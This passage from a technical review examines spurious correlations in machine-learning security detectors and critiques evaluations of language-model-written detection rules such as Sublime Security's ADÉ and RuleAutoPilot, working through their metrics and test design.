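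They generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same attack tool and closed each connection after the server had leaked data. The F1 score for Heartbleed fell from 1.0 to 0. Closing the connection after the leak doesn't affect the theft, so the long duration of the original attacks was incidental. The new replies were about as large as the old ones, so the forest must have relied on more than reply size, the feature at the top of the tree.

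The perfect score was weak evidence because the quarter of the dataset set aside for testing held as few as three Heartbleed samples. A detector that catches half of all attacks would catch all three one time in eight. A detection rule based on the flaw itself would compare a heartbeat message's stated size with its actual size. Summaries of a whole connection don't contain that comparison, so a detector trained on them could not learn it.

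### An intrusion detector that recognized the laboratory

The third model, nPrintML, was also trained on CIC-IDS-2017, but used the raw packet headers. It treated each header bit in the first five packets as a separate feature, for a total of 4,480. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1 score of 0.999.

The top of the extracted tree tested bits of the "time to live" field. The sending computer sets this number, and each router reduces it by one. In the laboratory, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the count at 64, and the flooding attack came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128. The model could therefore use the field to identify which machine had sent the packet.

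This time the researchers deleted the suspicious bits, retrained the model, and repeated this with each new set of prominent features until only the bits of one optional header field remained. The model still reached an F1 of 0.990. The dataset had so many features and so little variety that the model found another shortcut each time they removed one.

They then tried the original model on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. They used alerts from Suricata as labels, so they were judging the learned model against written rules.

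| Type of traffic | Flows tested | Share the model labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,337 | 80.6% |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0% |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 14.3% |

The average F1 was 0.282. Some of the "harmless" flows may have been attacks that Suricata missed, but such errors cannot explain a complete failure on 1,344 flows that Suricata did flag. The few successes were accidental. A port scan tries many ports to learn which services a machine runs. Most scans in the training data consisted of one packet, so the model had learned to look for a missing second packet, but most scanners on the campus network sent a second packet.

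These cases involve two removal tests. One alters the inputs to a finished model to measure what that model depends on, and the other removes a feature and retrains to measure what else in the dataset a model can learn from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) applied both to models that identify the author of a program from its source code. The training programs came from a contest whose participants pasted in personal templates full of unused code. Deleting the unused code from the test programs cut accuracy by 48%, but models retrained without it were only 6% to 7% less accurate than the originals. The original models had relied heavily on the templates, but unlike nPrintML's data, the programs also contained real differences in style.

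Trustee's trees are limited as evidence. Fifty runs on the Heartbleed model, without the final selection step, produced trees that mostly agreed with one another, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) found that Trustee and other explanation tools gave conflicting explanations for most of the detectors it examined. The altered inputs and new attacks provide stronger evidence in these cases, and the trees mainly helped suggest what to alter. Jacobs and colleagues caution that their few cases, chosen because the code and data were public, do not represent the whole literature.

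### Searching the data before training a model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for shortcuts in the data, independently of any model. They studied encrypted traffic, where the content is unreadable and a classifier has to rely on headers, sizes and timing. Their tool, BiasSeeker, extracts every field from every packet, measures how strongly each field is associated with the labels, and passes the highest-ranking fields to an expert.

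The measure is adjusted mutual information (AMI). For a field *X* and labels *Y*,

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (max(*H*ₓ, *H*ᵧ) − *E*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. *E* is the average value of *I* when the labels are randomly ordered, and *H*ₓ and *H*ᵧ are the uncertainty in the field and in the label. If 1,000 packets are split evenly between two classes, the label has one bit of uncertainty. A field with a different value for each class has *I* = 1 and *E* close to 0, so its AMI is close to 1. A serial number that differs on every packet also has *I* = 1, because each number occurs with only one label. This is true however the labels are ordered, so *E* is also 1 and the AMI is 0. The adjustment removes fields that seem to predict the label only because they have so many values.

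A high score can come from a shortcut or from a real sign of the class, so the last step needs an expert. The ranking can also miss fields that predict the label only in combination, because it scores each field separately.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 19 public datasets, covering VPN traffic, malware and the identification of mobile apps. Network addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three tasks. The researchers sorted the suspicious fields into three types:

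- Identifiers, such as addresses, ports and the server name that a client sends when it opens an encrypted connection. These can reveal the label directly, and the people who built a dataset may even have used them to assign it.
- Absolute values, such as timestamps and sequence numbers, whose leading digits barely change within a session and so identify the session. The difference between two timestamps is more meaningful, because it gives the time between packets.
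- Fields that reflect the network more than the application, such as the time to live and the window size, which states how much data a computer is ready to receive.

When the same apps ran on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets, the distribution of window sizes shifted far more than that of packet lengths. The divergence between the two networks was 2.36 for window sizes and 0.06 for packet lengths. A model that learned an app's window sizes on one network could easily fail on the other.

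To measure the effect of removing fields, they blanked or randomized the fields in six of the datasets. The table gives the accuracy of NetMamba, a large pre-trained traffic model.

| Dataset | Task | All fields | Addresses and ports blanked | Server name blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | apps | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | apps | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | VPN | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
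| SurfsharkVPN | VPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | malware | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware | malware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

Accuracy fell on all six datasets without addresses and ports. The paper says the same of the server name, but its figures show that NetMamba became slightly more accurate on three datasets without it. The largest loss was on ransomware, where the model had to choose among ten families. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and the model lost roughly a third of its advantage over that baseline.

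Most of the other losses are small, but they aren't reassuring, because the training and test data still came from the same recordings. A model without addresses could rely on some other accident of the dataset, as nPrintML did. A fall in accuracy when a field is removed shows that the field was useful on that dataset. Data from elsewhere is needed to show whether the field was a shortcut and whether the model is better off without it. The method in *ShortcutCatcher*, by Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, compares a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on a second dataset from a different setting.

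### Malware detectors and the empty space in a file

Some malware detectors read a program file byte by byte, without features chosen in advance. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) studied how much such models depend on parts of a Windows program that don't affect what it does. They focused mainly on slack bytes, the unused space that the compiler leaves between sections of the file because each section must begin at a regular position.

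The team examined two existing networks, MalConv and BBDNN, on 210 malicious and 210 harmless programs. The malicious set had 30 programs from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and the harmless programs came from the system folder of a new Windows 11 installation. The team measured each byte's influence with integrated gradients, a method that moves from an empty file to the real one, here in 50 small steps, and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each byte along the way. For each region of the file, they squared these values, added them up and divided the sum by the total for the whole file.

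| Model and files | Compiled code | Slack bytes | Obsolete DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% |

The compiled code had the most influence in every case, but on harmless files, empty space accounted for a quarter of the influence in one model and two fifths in the other. The slack bytes in that space are incidental by the removal test, because the program runs the same way whatever they contain.

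Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and 420 files and two models are too few to support a general figure. All the harmless files came from Microsoft's operating system, so the contrast between harmless and malicious files may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software. The team did not adjust for the size of each region, and a larger region can collect more influence just by having more bytes. Both networks read only the beginning of a long file, up to one megabyte for MalConv and 100 kilobytes for BBDNN, which may explain why data appended to the end of a program had no measured influence.

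The study also measured influence rather than accuracy. It did not blank the slack bytes and count how many files each model then misclassified. That test matters because, in the VPN case, changing the three bytes that seemed to explain everything had no effect on the score.

### How common these errors are

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers that used machine learning, all from the field's four leading conferences over ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, meaning that the data does not represent the real problem well, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and spurious correlations were fully present in 20%. The 20% figure is probably too low, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also often could not tell whether a model used a spurious correlation, because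 the researchers had not tried to explain the model's decisions.

They also showed how the first error leads to the second. Researchers often take Android apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million. About 80% of its apps come from Google's official store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore collect mostly apps from Google's store as harmless examples and mostly apps from Chinese markets as malware.

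Arp and colleagues built one dataset of this kind, with 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. In a second dataset, they kept the harmless apps but took the malware from Google's store too. DREBIN, a well-known detector, had a recall of 96.4% on the first and 84.6% on the second. One of the model's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so it had at least partly learned to recognize the store. Malware that gets into the official store may also be harder to detect, which could account for some of the drop in recall. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, a program that called every app harmless would be 91% accurate.

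A simple baseline can expose such a dataset without any explanation tool. Kitsune, a detector made up of several neural networks, calculates 115 statistics for each packet. Its developers tested it on a staged outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other connected devices. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The staged attack sent packets at a rate so far above normal that the test could not show whether Kitsune had learned anything subtler. Jacobs and colleagues later spread the attack's packets out over time, and Kitsune then scored them in the same range as harmless traffic. Neither team concluded that Kitsune would fail on other attacks.

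The public datasets are part of the problem. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis in which Flood and colleagues found recurring faults in seven popular intrusion-detection benchmarks, such as wrong labels, ambiguous ground truth and artificial variety.

A more recent review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), covered 72 papers on large language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It found spurious correlations in 22 of them (31%), but rated the problem as only likely in 17 of those. Just two papers discussed it. The two reviews used different criteria on different kinds of research, so the figures don't show whether practice has improved.

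Evertz and colleagues also describe a test from the literature in which language models with top scores at finding vulnerable functions could not distinguish those functions from versions that a programmer had fixed. A fixed function keeps nearly every feature of the original except the flaw, so the comparison shows whether a model responds to the flaw or to the surrounding code.

### When a non-causal feature is still worth using

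Defenders deploy rules for known domains and addresses knowing that the rules work only until attackers switch to new ones. A model that has learned such a feature can also be useful until attackers change it, even though the model hasn't identified what the attack needs in order to work.

Published work on shortcuts largely accepts that a feature specific to one setting can be useful there. Wang and colleagues allow a suspicious field to be kept if someone first examines it and judges that it will stay reliable where the detector will run. They note that a server name can be a valid way to identify an app but a fragile way to detect malware, because malware authors can change it, and that addresses may work well in a factory network whose layout never changes. Arp and colleagues likewise say that a spurious correlation in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and ask researchers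 to state the detector's purpose in advance. For security, they also ask researchers to assume in most cases an adversary who studies the detector and looks for its weaknesses.

The objection holds for only some of the features described above. The domain name is a property of real attacks, at least for a while, but the time-to-live values in CIC-IDS-2017 came from the laboratory setup. The model that used them failed on campus traffic, even though presumably no one there was trying to evade it. Under the survey's distinction, a world-induced correlation may work until something changes, while a sampling-induced one may never work outside the dataset. A test on data from the intended network can separate the two, but it can't predict how long a world-induced correlation will last.

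The defender also has to know whether a detector will need updating. Someone who deploys a network with an F1 of 0.999 doesn't expect to update it the way they would a list of domains, and the score gives them no reason to expect it.

### What carries over to written rules

Written rules can face the same checks as these models, including attacks with one feature deliberately changed and a comparison with something very simple.

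A rule is far easier to explain than a machine-learning model. Trustee needed hundreds of trees to approximate a model, and the unpruned tree for the Heartbleed detector had 899 nodes. An analyst can read the conditions of a Snort or Suricata rule directly, and would immediately question a required time to live of 64.

Rules also fail more simply than networks. The VPN network kept working after three of its bytes changed because other bytes carried the same information. A rule that requires all of its strings stops matching if any one is missing. Changing one feature at a time therefore shows clearly how each condition affects such a rule, but it can be misleading for a network.

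However, an analyst can read a condition without knowing whether the attack needs it. Polygraph's ordered signature for Apache-Knacker was short and legible, but it still seems to have contained a trace of the program that generated the samples. The time-to-live condition looks wrong only to someone who knows what the field means, and many strings in malware traffic offer no such hint. A rule that matches a path such as "/gate.php" in a web request has the same text whether the path is fixed in every copy of a malware family or the operator chooses a new one each week.

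## Email rules written by a language model from one message: Sublime Security's ADÉ

A rule writer with only one sample cannot compare it with others to see what varies, so it has to judge which features matter from general knowledge of how attacks work. The email security company Sublime Security sells a system called ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) that uses a large language model to write a detection rule from a single malicious email.

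Bertiger and six colleagues at Sublime Security published a test of ADÉ, the company's own product, in September 2025. Company staff also wrote the human rules used for comparison, labelled the emails and chose the messages given to ADÉ. The figures are still informative, and many are unfavourable to the product.

### From one email to a rule

ADÉ is an agent, meaning a language model that can run other programs and act on the results. It works in a loop:

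1. It examines the email's headers, text, links, attachments and sender.
2. It searches the company's existing rules for ones that deal with similar threats.
3. It writes a rule in MQL, the company's rule language, usually combining several kinds of evidence.
4. It checks that the rule has valid syntax and matches the original email.
5. It runs the rule on past mail, and helper agents assess how many of the matches are real attacks and how robust the rule is.
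6. It revises the rule and repeats the tests until the results are acceptable, then passes it to a reviewer.

The search of past mail reveals which harmless messages a draft rule flags, but not which attacks it misses. This feedback therefore probably pushes ADÉ more toward narrowing a rule than broadening it.

### The holdout comparison

The team chose 18 human-written rules from the company's production ruleset, the Core Feed, aiming for a variety of attacks and favouring rules likely to match something in the test mail. They withheld one rule at a time from ADÉ's library and gave ADÉ a representative email, picked by a human expert, that the missing rule would have caught. They then ran the human rule and ADÉ's rule on about 45,000 emails that people had submitted to the company for analysis over 14 days.

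The 18 rules include two for scripts in SVG files (images that can contain program code) and two for HTML smuggling, which hides malicious content inside a web page. When the team withheld one rule from a pair, ADÉ may still have been able to consult the other.

The test mail also presumably contained a much higher share of attacks than an ordinary inbox, because people tend to submit messages that look suspicious. A higher share of attacks raises the precision of any rule. The paper also doesn't describe the mail that ADÉ searched while revising its rules as separate from the mail used for scoring. If the two overlapped, ADÉ could have eliminated some false positives before the rules were scored.

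### What the eleven pairs of rules found

Bertiger and colleagues give full figures for 11 of the 18 rules. The last two columns of the table show their accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Target of the rule | Human: attacks found | Human: false positives | ADÉ: attacks found | ADÉ: false positives | Human score | ADÉ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback phishing (a PDF that asks the victim to phone) | 756 | 9 | 31 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
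| Script in an SVG file inside an attached email | 276 | 0 | 239 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| HTML smuggling | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.813 | 0.625 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Phishing through Microsoft Dynamics 365 forms | 57 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
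| Piano giveaway scam | 99 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 0.780 | 0.737 |
| Fake photo-sharing spam | 231 | 9 | 202 | 0 | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| Explicit Google Group invitations | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Suspected lookalike domains | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Total | 3,345 | 66 | 740 | 16 | | |

In total, ADÉ's rules found 22% as many attacks as the human-written rules. Three rules, those for business fraud, callback phishing and fake voicemail, account for 98% of the difference. Each found less than 5% as many attacks as its human-written counterpart. The median ADÉ rule found 70% as many, and the rule for Dynamics 365 forms found almost as many.

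ADÉ's rule for Coinbase impersonation was broader than the human-written one. It found 83 more attacks but also produced 14 more false positives. All 16 of ADÉ's false positives came from this rule. Across all eleven rules, precision was 97.9% for ADÉ and 98.1% for the human authors.

The published counts do not show how many messages both rules in a pair caught. For example, the six voicemail messages that ADÉ's rule caught may or may not be among the 304 caught by the human-written rule.

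### How the accuracy score treats a narrow rule

The accuracy score leaves out recall. It combines precision with a measure of what a rule adds to the rest of the ruleset:

score = ½ × (TP / (TP + FP) + U / (TP + FP))

U is the number of malicious messages that no other rule in the Core Feed caught. Counting these separately makes sense because an eleventh rule adds little when ten already flag the same attack.

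For fake voicemail notices, ADÉ's rule matched six messages. All six were malicious, and other rules had missed five of them:

½ × (6/6 + 5/6) = 0.917

The human rule matched 344 messages, of which 304 were malicious and 264 were unique to it:

½ × (304/344 + 264/344) = 0.826

The human rule found 264 attacks that no other rule caught, while ADÉ's found five, but the human rule received the lower score. Both parts of the score are divided by the number of matches, so how much a rule finds doesn't affect its score. A rule that matched only one email would score a perfect 1.000 if that email was malicious and no other rule caught it.

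The two scores differ in ten of the eleven pairs, and in six of those, the rule that found fewer attacks scored higher. Five of the six are the only pairs in which ADÉ's rule scored higher. In the sixth, Coinbase, the human rule scored higher although ADÉ's found more attacks.

Six matches are also too few to establish high precision. If only 70% of a rule's matches were malicious, a sample of six would still be all malicious about 12% of the time.

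Because both rules ran on the same mail, a simpler comparison is the ratio of attacks each one found. ADÉ's voicemail rule found about 2% as many as the human rule, though this ratio isn't true recall.

### The brittleness score

The team also wanted to know how easily an attacker could get around a rule. They estimated this from the rule's text, with a formula that gives a number from 0 to 100:

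*B* = 100 / (1 + e^(*k*(*R*/*P* − *x*₀)))

*R* is the sum of the rewards for conditions the team considered robust, and *P* is the sum of the penalties for conditions it considered brittle. Rewards go to approximate matching and to behavioural conditions, such as whether the organization rarely hears from the sender, whether the sender's domain has a poor reputation, and a language-analysis tool's output for the message. Penalties go to exact matches on network addresses, domains or file hashes. The constant *x*₀ is the ratio of rewards to penalties at which a rule scores 50, and *k* sets how sharply the score changes around that point.

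The paper does not give the constants or the weights. If both constants were 1, a rule with equal rewards and penalties would score 50, one with twice as many rewards as penalties 27, and one with three times as many 12. Robustness is 1 − *B*/100, where *B* is the brittleness score.

Of the 22 rules, 21 scored between 66.3 and 72.5. The averages were 68.8 for the human rules and 69.1 for ADÉ's.

| Target of the rule | Attacks found by the human rule for each one ADÉ's found | Human brittleness | ADÉ brittleness |
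|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notices | 51 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| Business fraud | 44 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Callback phishing | 24 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Script in an SVG file | 1.2 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| Coinbase impersonation | 0.3 | 59.8 | 71.7 |

Bertiger and colleagues took the similar brittleness scores as a sign that ADÉ writes high-quality rules. The scores suggest that ADÉ wasn't just copying domains and file hashes from the sample, since a rule made that way should have scored differently from the human ones. But the scores had no visible relation to how much a rule caught. The two business-fraud rules differ by 0.2 points in brittleness, yet one found 44 times as many attacks as the other.

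It is also unclear whether a high score is good or bad. The paper labels these numbers as brittleness, so a high value should be bad. But in the company's own article on the test, Filar and Bertiger (2025) describe a robustness score from 0 to 100, where anything above 68 indicates a durable rule. Most of the rules are durable if the table lists robustness, but all of them are fairly brittle if the label is right. The human and ADÉ rules score similarly either way, but the interpretation of the Coinbase result reverses. ADÉ's rule found more than three times as many attacks there, and its score means it is either much more brittle than the human rule or much more robust.

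### Why the text did not show how narrow a rule was

The paper prints the two rules for scripts in SVG files side by side. ADÉ's rule requires four things: an attached email that mentions an SVG file, signs of encoded script, the recipient's address somewhere in the attachment, and a sender who is unfamiliar or fails an authentication check. None of these is a fixed domain, address or hash, and each has a sensible comment explaining it.

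Filar and Bertiger present the third condition as evidence that ADÉ was reasoning about the attacker's intent, because attackers often include the recipient's address to make a fake page more convincing. That is good background knowledge, but a script can run whether or not the file contains the address, so the condition is incidental by the removal test, even though it describes behaviour. It seems to have done little harm here, since the rule found 239 attacks and the human-written rule found 276. Most of the attacks in those two weeks must have included the recipient's address. If few of them had, the same rule would have found very little, and its brittleness score would have been the same.

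A rule's breadth depends on how often each of its conditions holds among the attack's variants. Suppose a rule requires five independent conditions. It matches 77% of variants if each condition holds for 95% of them, but only 3% if each holds for half. The rule's text is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart without knowing more about the attack.

The score may even move in the wrong direction, because the published formula doesn't distinguish conditions that are alternatives from conditions that must all hold. Adding another required behavioural condition increases the rewards and so improves the score, even though it can only narrow the rule.

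### One message against a whole corpus

Bertiger and colleagues expected ADÉ's rules to be narrower because the human experts had used a large collection of messages to write rules covering a broad type of behaviour, while ADÉ's task was to deal with one email. The team called the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges". Human experts can also improve a rule over time. Sublime Security created the human-written SVG rule in March 2025 and last updated it in August, according to the rule's public page, *Attachment* (2025).

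This explanation fits the overall result but not the differences between rules. ADÉ wrote all eleven rules from one message each, yet they found from 2% to more than 350% as many messages as the human rule did. Some of this variation probably comes from the attacks. Messages that abuse one company's online forms are likely to resemble one another, while fraudsters can word a fake request for payment in many ways. The choice of message may also matter, but the paper reports only one message per rule, so its effect is unknown.

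The human rules also differ in scope, which makes it hard to say whether ADÉ memorized its samples. The business-fraud rule may cover dozens of unrelated scams that share only the mismatched reply address. A rule written from one of those scams could catch every later message of the same scam and still find only 35 of the 1,557. That rule would be narrow, but it would have generalized to the rest of its scam. A rule that depended on a phrase the scammer soon dropped could also find 35. Telling these cases apart would require sorting the messages by campaign and checking how many from the sample's own campaign each rule caught.

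Filar and Bertiger list a similar measure called net-new coverage, which is the additional share of a known campaign that the company catches when it adds the new rule to its existing ones. They report no figures for it.

Sublime also defends narrow rules as useful because ADÉ can close a specific gap quickly while human engineers work on broader ones. ADÉ's low cost supports this. It needed at most three attempts to produce a valid rule, and the model cost between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule, or about $28 for all eleven. At that price, a company can afford to write a new rule for every attack it misses. But if each rule stops working as soon as the attacker changes the message, the company has to miss another attack before it can write the next rule.

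### Automatic activation and the tests still to come

In the 2025 test, a match usually led to further checks by a model or a person, and a reviewer approved each rule. In March 2026, Williams, La and Perennial announced in *ADÉ is now generally available* that customers could let ADÉ activate rules without an analyst. According to the product's documentation, Sublime Security's *ADÉ*, ADÉ tests each rule on the customer's own mail, by default from the last 14 days, and activates it if its precision clears a threshold that the customer sets (99% by default). Unless the customer changes the setting, an activated rule against malicious mail quarantines the messages it matches.

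A high threshold makes sense when a mistake hides legitimate mail, but it also favors narrow rules. Applied to the 2025 figures, a 99% threshold would have activated ten of ADÉ's eleven rules, including the voicemail rule with six matches. It would have held back only the Coinbase rule, the one that found more attacks than its human-written counterpart. Six of the eleven human-written rules would also have failed. The documentation warns that a small number of matches can inflate the precision score and tells reviewers to check the number, but with automatic activation there may be no reviewer.

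Bertiger and colleagues left the most relevant test, running the rules against automatically generated variants of each threat, to future work. They expected it to help ADÉ write broader rules. Filar and Bertiger acknowledge that the robustness score comes from analysing a rule's text rather than from testing it against real attempts at evasion. The company's next evaluation paper, *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (Luthra, Jain and colleagues, 2026), studied how to tell whether an agent learns from corrections when few labelled examples exist. It was concerned with the company's other agent, which classifies emails, and did not test ADÉ's rules on variants.

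Generated variants are only one source of new instances. Rehman and colleagues used other captures of the same malware family. Later mail from the same campaign would serve a similar purpose for ADÉ, provided nobody had used it to revise the rule.

An independent experiment with log rules also found that a single score was a poor guide to quality. In *Context-Aware SIEM Rule Generation with LLMs*, Schafhauzer, Kapelinski and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write rules that would rate the severity of login records as an analyst at a described organization would. Adding these rules to the standard ones lowered accuracy on 1,000 records from 63.3% to 58.9%. The model had been told that a login from outside the approved addresses was the strongest warning sign, and most of its rules for outside addresses raised the severity whether or not the login had succeeded. Schafhauzer and colleagues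 recommend replaying rules on logs from a later period, running tests that exercise specific attack behaviours, and having experts review the rules without knowing who wrote them.

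## Network rules written by a language model and tested on other malware samples: RuleAutoPilot

Sublime Security's figures could not show whether ADÉ's narrow rules had memorized their samples. Malware samples are usually labeled by family, which allows a closer test. Rehman and colleagues built RuleAutoPilot, which writes Suricata rules from one capture of malware traffic, and tested each capture's rules on other captures of the same family. They published the results in September 2026. A Virginia Tech thesis from June 2026, *Synthesizing Deployable Suricata Rules from Raw Network Traffic*, describes an earlier version called RulePilot.

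### From a capture to a tested rule

RuleAutoPilot needs no threat report, vulnerability description or family name. It works in five steps:

1. It runs a suspicious file in an isolated test machine and records the traffic, or starts from an existing capture. It then divides the capture into flows and extracts the fields that Suricata can match, such as domain names and web addresses.
2. It removes flows that match a library of harmless background traffic, such as update checks and clock synchronization. The researchers built this library by running 981 harmless programs.
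3. A language model decides which of the remaining flows matter and writes rules for them. One prompt asks for rules that match content, and another for rules that count events over time, such as repeated connections to one server.
4. The system checks that Suricata can load each rule, that the rule fires on the source capture, and that it stays silent on a collection of harmless captures.
5. If a rule fails a check, the system tries to repair it. It corrects some faults with fixed rewrites, such as reversing the direction of traffic. For others, it sends the model the error and the relevant flows. It drops the rule after three failed attempts.

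The filter in the second step cut the median capture from 65 flows to 12. It removed 88.8% of the background flows and 2.0% of the flows that set off an expert rule. This halved the text the model had to process but barely changed the quality of the rules.

The model's instructions discourage rules that depend only on an incidental address or port. If several flows share a pattern, the model should write one rule for the part that stays the same. But flows from a single run of a program can share many features that the next run lacks.

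The prompt for repairing rules that raise false alarms suggests adding content that occurs in the malware traffic but not in the harmless traffic. The timestamp that spoiled Polygraph's and Hamsa's signatures would have met this criterion. The prompt had few chances to do harm in the main run because only three rules needed this repair.

### A score for agreement with expert rules

To grade the rules, Rehman and colleagues ran them alongside the expert-written Emerging Threats Open (ET Open) rules and compared which flows each set flagged. If *G* is the set of flows that the generated rules flag and *E* is the set that the expert rules flag, then

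precision = flows in both *G* and *E* / flows in *G*

recall = flows in both *G* and *E* / flows in *E*

The flow-alignment score combines precision and recall as an F1 score. If the expert rules flag four flows and the generated rules flag five, with three in common, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and the score is 0.67. The researchers calculated the score for each capture and averaged the results, counting a capture as zero if the system produced no rule for it.

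The corpus had 1,296 malware captures from 192 families, and each capture set off at least one ET Open rule. It therefore contained no malware that the expert rules missed completely, and a new rule would be most useful for detecting such malware.

With gpt-oss-120b, a model that organizations can run on their own computers, RuleAutoPilot scored 0.54. The researchers also measured the effect of adding the checks one at a time:

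| Checks in use | Precision | Recall | Score | Harmless captures with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.531 | 0.443 | 0.091% |
| Syntax | 0.445 | 0.549 | 0.456 | 0.091% |
| Syntax and source capture | 0.506 | 0.679 | 0.537 | 0.128% |
| Syntax, source capture and harmless traffic | 0.507 | 0.680 | 0.539 | 0.006% |

Most of the improvement comes from replaying rules on the source capture. This gain must have come from repairing rules until they fired. Rehman and colleagues attribute it to discarding rules that never fire, but those rules flag no flows, so discarding them can't change the score. Some of the repairs probably made rules too broad, which would explain why false alarms rose at the same stage.

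The check on harmless traffic then removed nearly all the false alarms, lowering the average false-alarm rate by 0.122 percentage points. A few bad rules could account for the whole drop, because the rules from just one of the 1,296 malware captures would raise the average by about 0.077 points if they fired on every harmless capture.

The final rate of 0.006% comes from 200 harmless captures that the acceptance check had not used. But these captures were among the 981 that supplied the library of harmless traffic, so the system had already learned to filter out similar flows. Each capture also recorded a single program running in a test machine, and an office network carries much more varied traffic. An appendix that pools the results differently gives a rate of 0.08%.

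Experts may still object to rules that pass automatic checks. Di Filippo and colleagues had ten experts review model-written network rules from a system other than RuleAutoPilot. The experts considered the rules only partly fit for deployment because of low specificity and, in 12% of cases, faulty logic.

### Other samples of the same family

A rule that contains only the one domain in its sample can pass all three of RuleAutoPilot's checks. To see how far the rules generalized, Rehman and colleagues replayed the rules from each capture on every other capture with a family label. The system had produced valid rules for 1,074 of the 1,281 labelled captures, which gave nearly 1.4 million pairs of source and target captures. For comparison, the researchers took the ET Open rules that had fired on each source capture and replayed those on the same targets.

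| Target capture | Rules | Trigger rate | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | ET Open | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Same family | RuleAutoPilot | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Other family | ET Open | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Other family | RuleAutoPilot | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The trigger rate is the share of pairs in which at least one rule fired, even if it fired on the wrong flow. Precision is the share of flows flagged by the rules that ET Open also flags in the target capture. Recall is the share of the flows that ET Open flags that the rules also found.

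The expert rules have perfect precision by definition, because ET Open's own alerts are the standard. This inflates their score. With the same recall of 0.60 but RuleAutoPilot's precision of 0.83, they would have scored 0.70. Recall is the fairer comparison, and the generated rules come close to the expert rules on it.

This is much better evidence of generalization than a match on the source capture. The generated rules also came much closer to the expert rules than ADÉ's did, but the expert rules in this test were often narrow. In 45% of same-family pairs of captures, no ET Open rule that fired on one capture also fired on the other.

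A rule can also pass the family test by memorizing. Two captures may come from the same operator and contact the same server, and a rule that names that server's domain will work on both. The researchers grouped pairs only by family, so the results don't show how well the rules worked after an operator changed servers.

One family, AsyncRAT, also has a large influence on the result. AsyncRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, accounts for 271 of the 1,281 captures. A family with *n* captures supplies *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, so AsyncRAT supplies roughly three quarters of all same-family pairs. Its exact weight in the score is unclear because the researchers pooled flows rather than pairs, but the score of 0.67 may mostly reflect AsyncRAT.

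Copies of AsyncRAT can share features that the malware doesn't need. The network-security company Corelight shows a detection based on the program's default certificate, which carries the name "AsyncRAT Server". Every operator who keeps the default certificate produces traffic with that name. A rule that matches the name could do very well when tested on other AsyncRAT samples, although the malware would presumably work with a different certificate.

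### Why a low score on other families is partly desirable

A rule for one malware family usually shouldn't match another, so its recall and score on other families should be close to zero. The expert rules' 0.16 is therefore not a target that RuleAutoPilot should have reached.

The precision of 0.38 is more of a concern, because it means that ET Open did not flag 62% of the flows that RuleAutoPilot's rules flagged in other families. Some of these may have been malicious traffic that ET Open missed. Others were probably background traffic, which would suggest that the rules matched a feature of the test machine or of ordinary software.

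It can be useful for a rule to fire on other malware families, because different families can use the same technique. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) studied the rules at a commercial security operations center, where analysts monitor customers' networks. One rule, last updated in 2014, described the pattern of the domain names that the Zeus malware generates. Years later it detected a different infection that generated names in a similar way, which a rule listing one Zeus domain could not have done.

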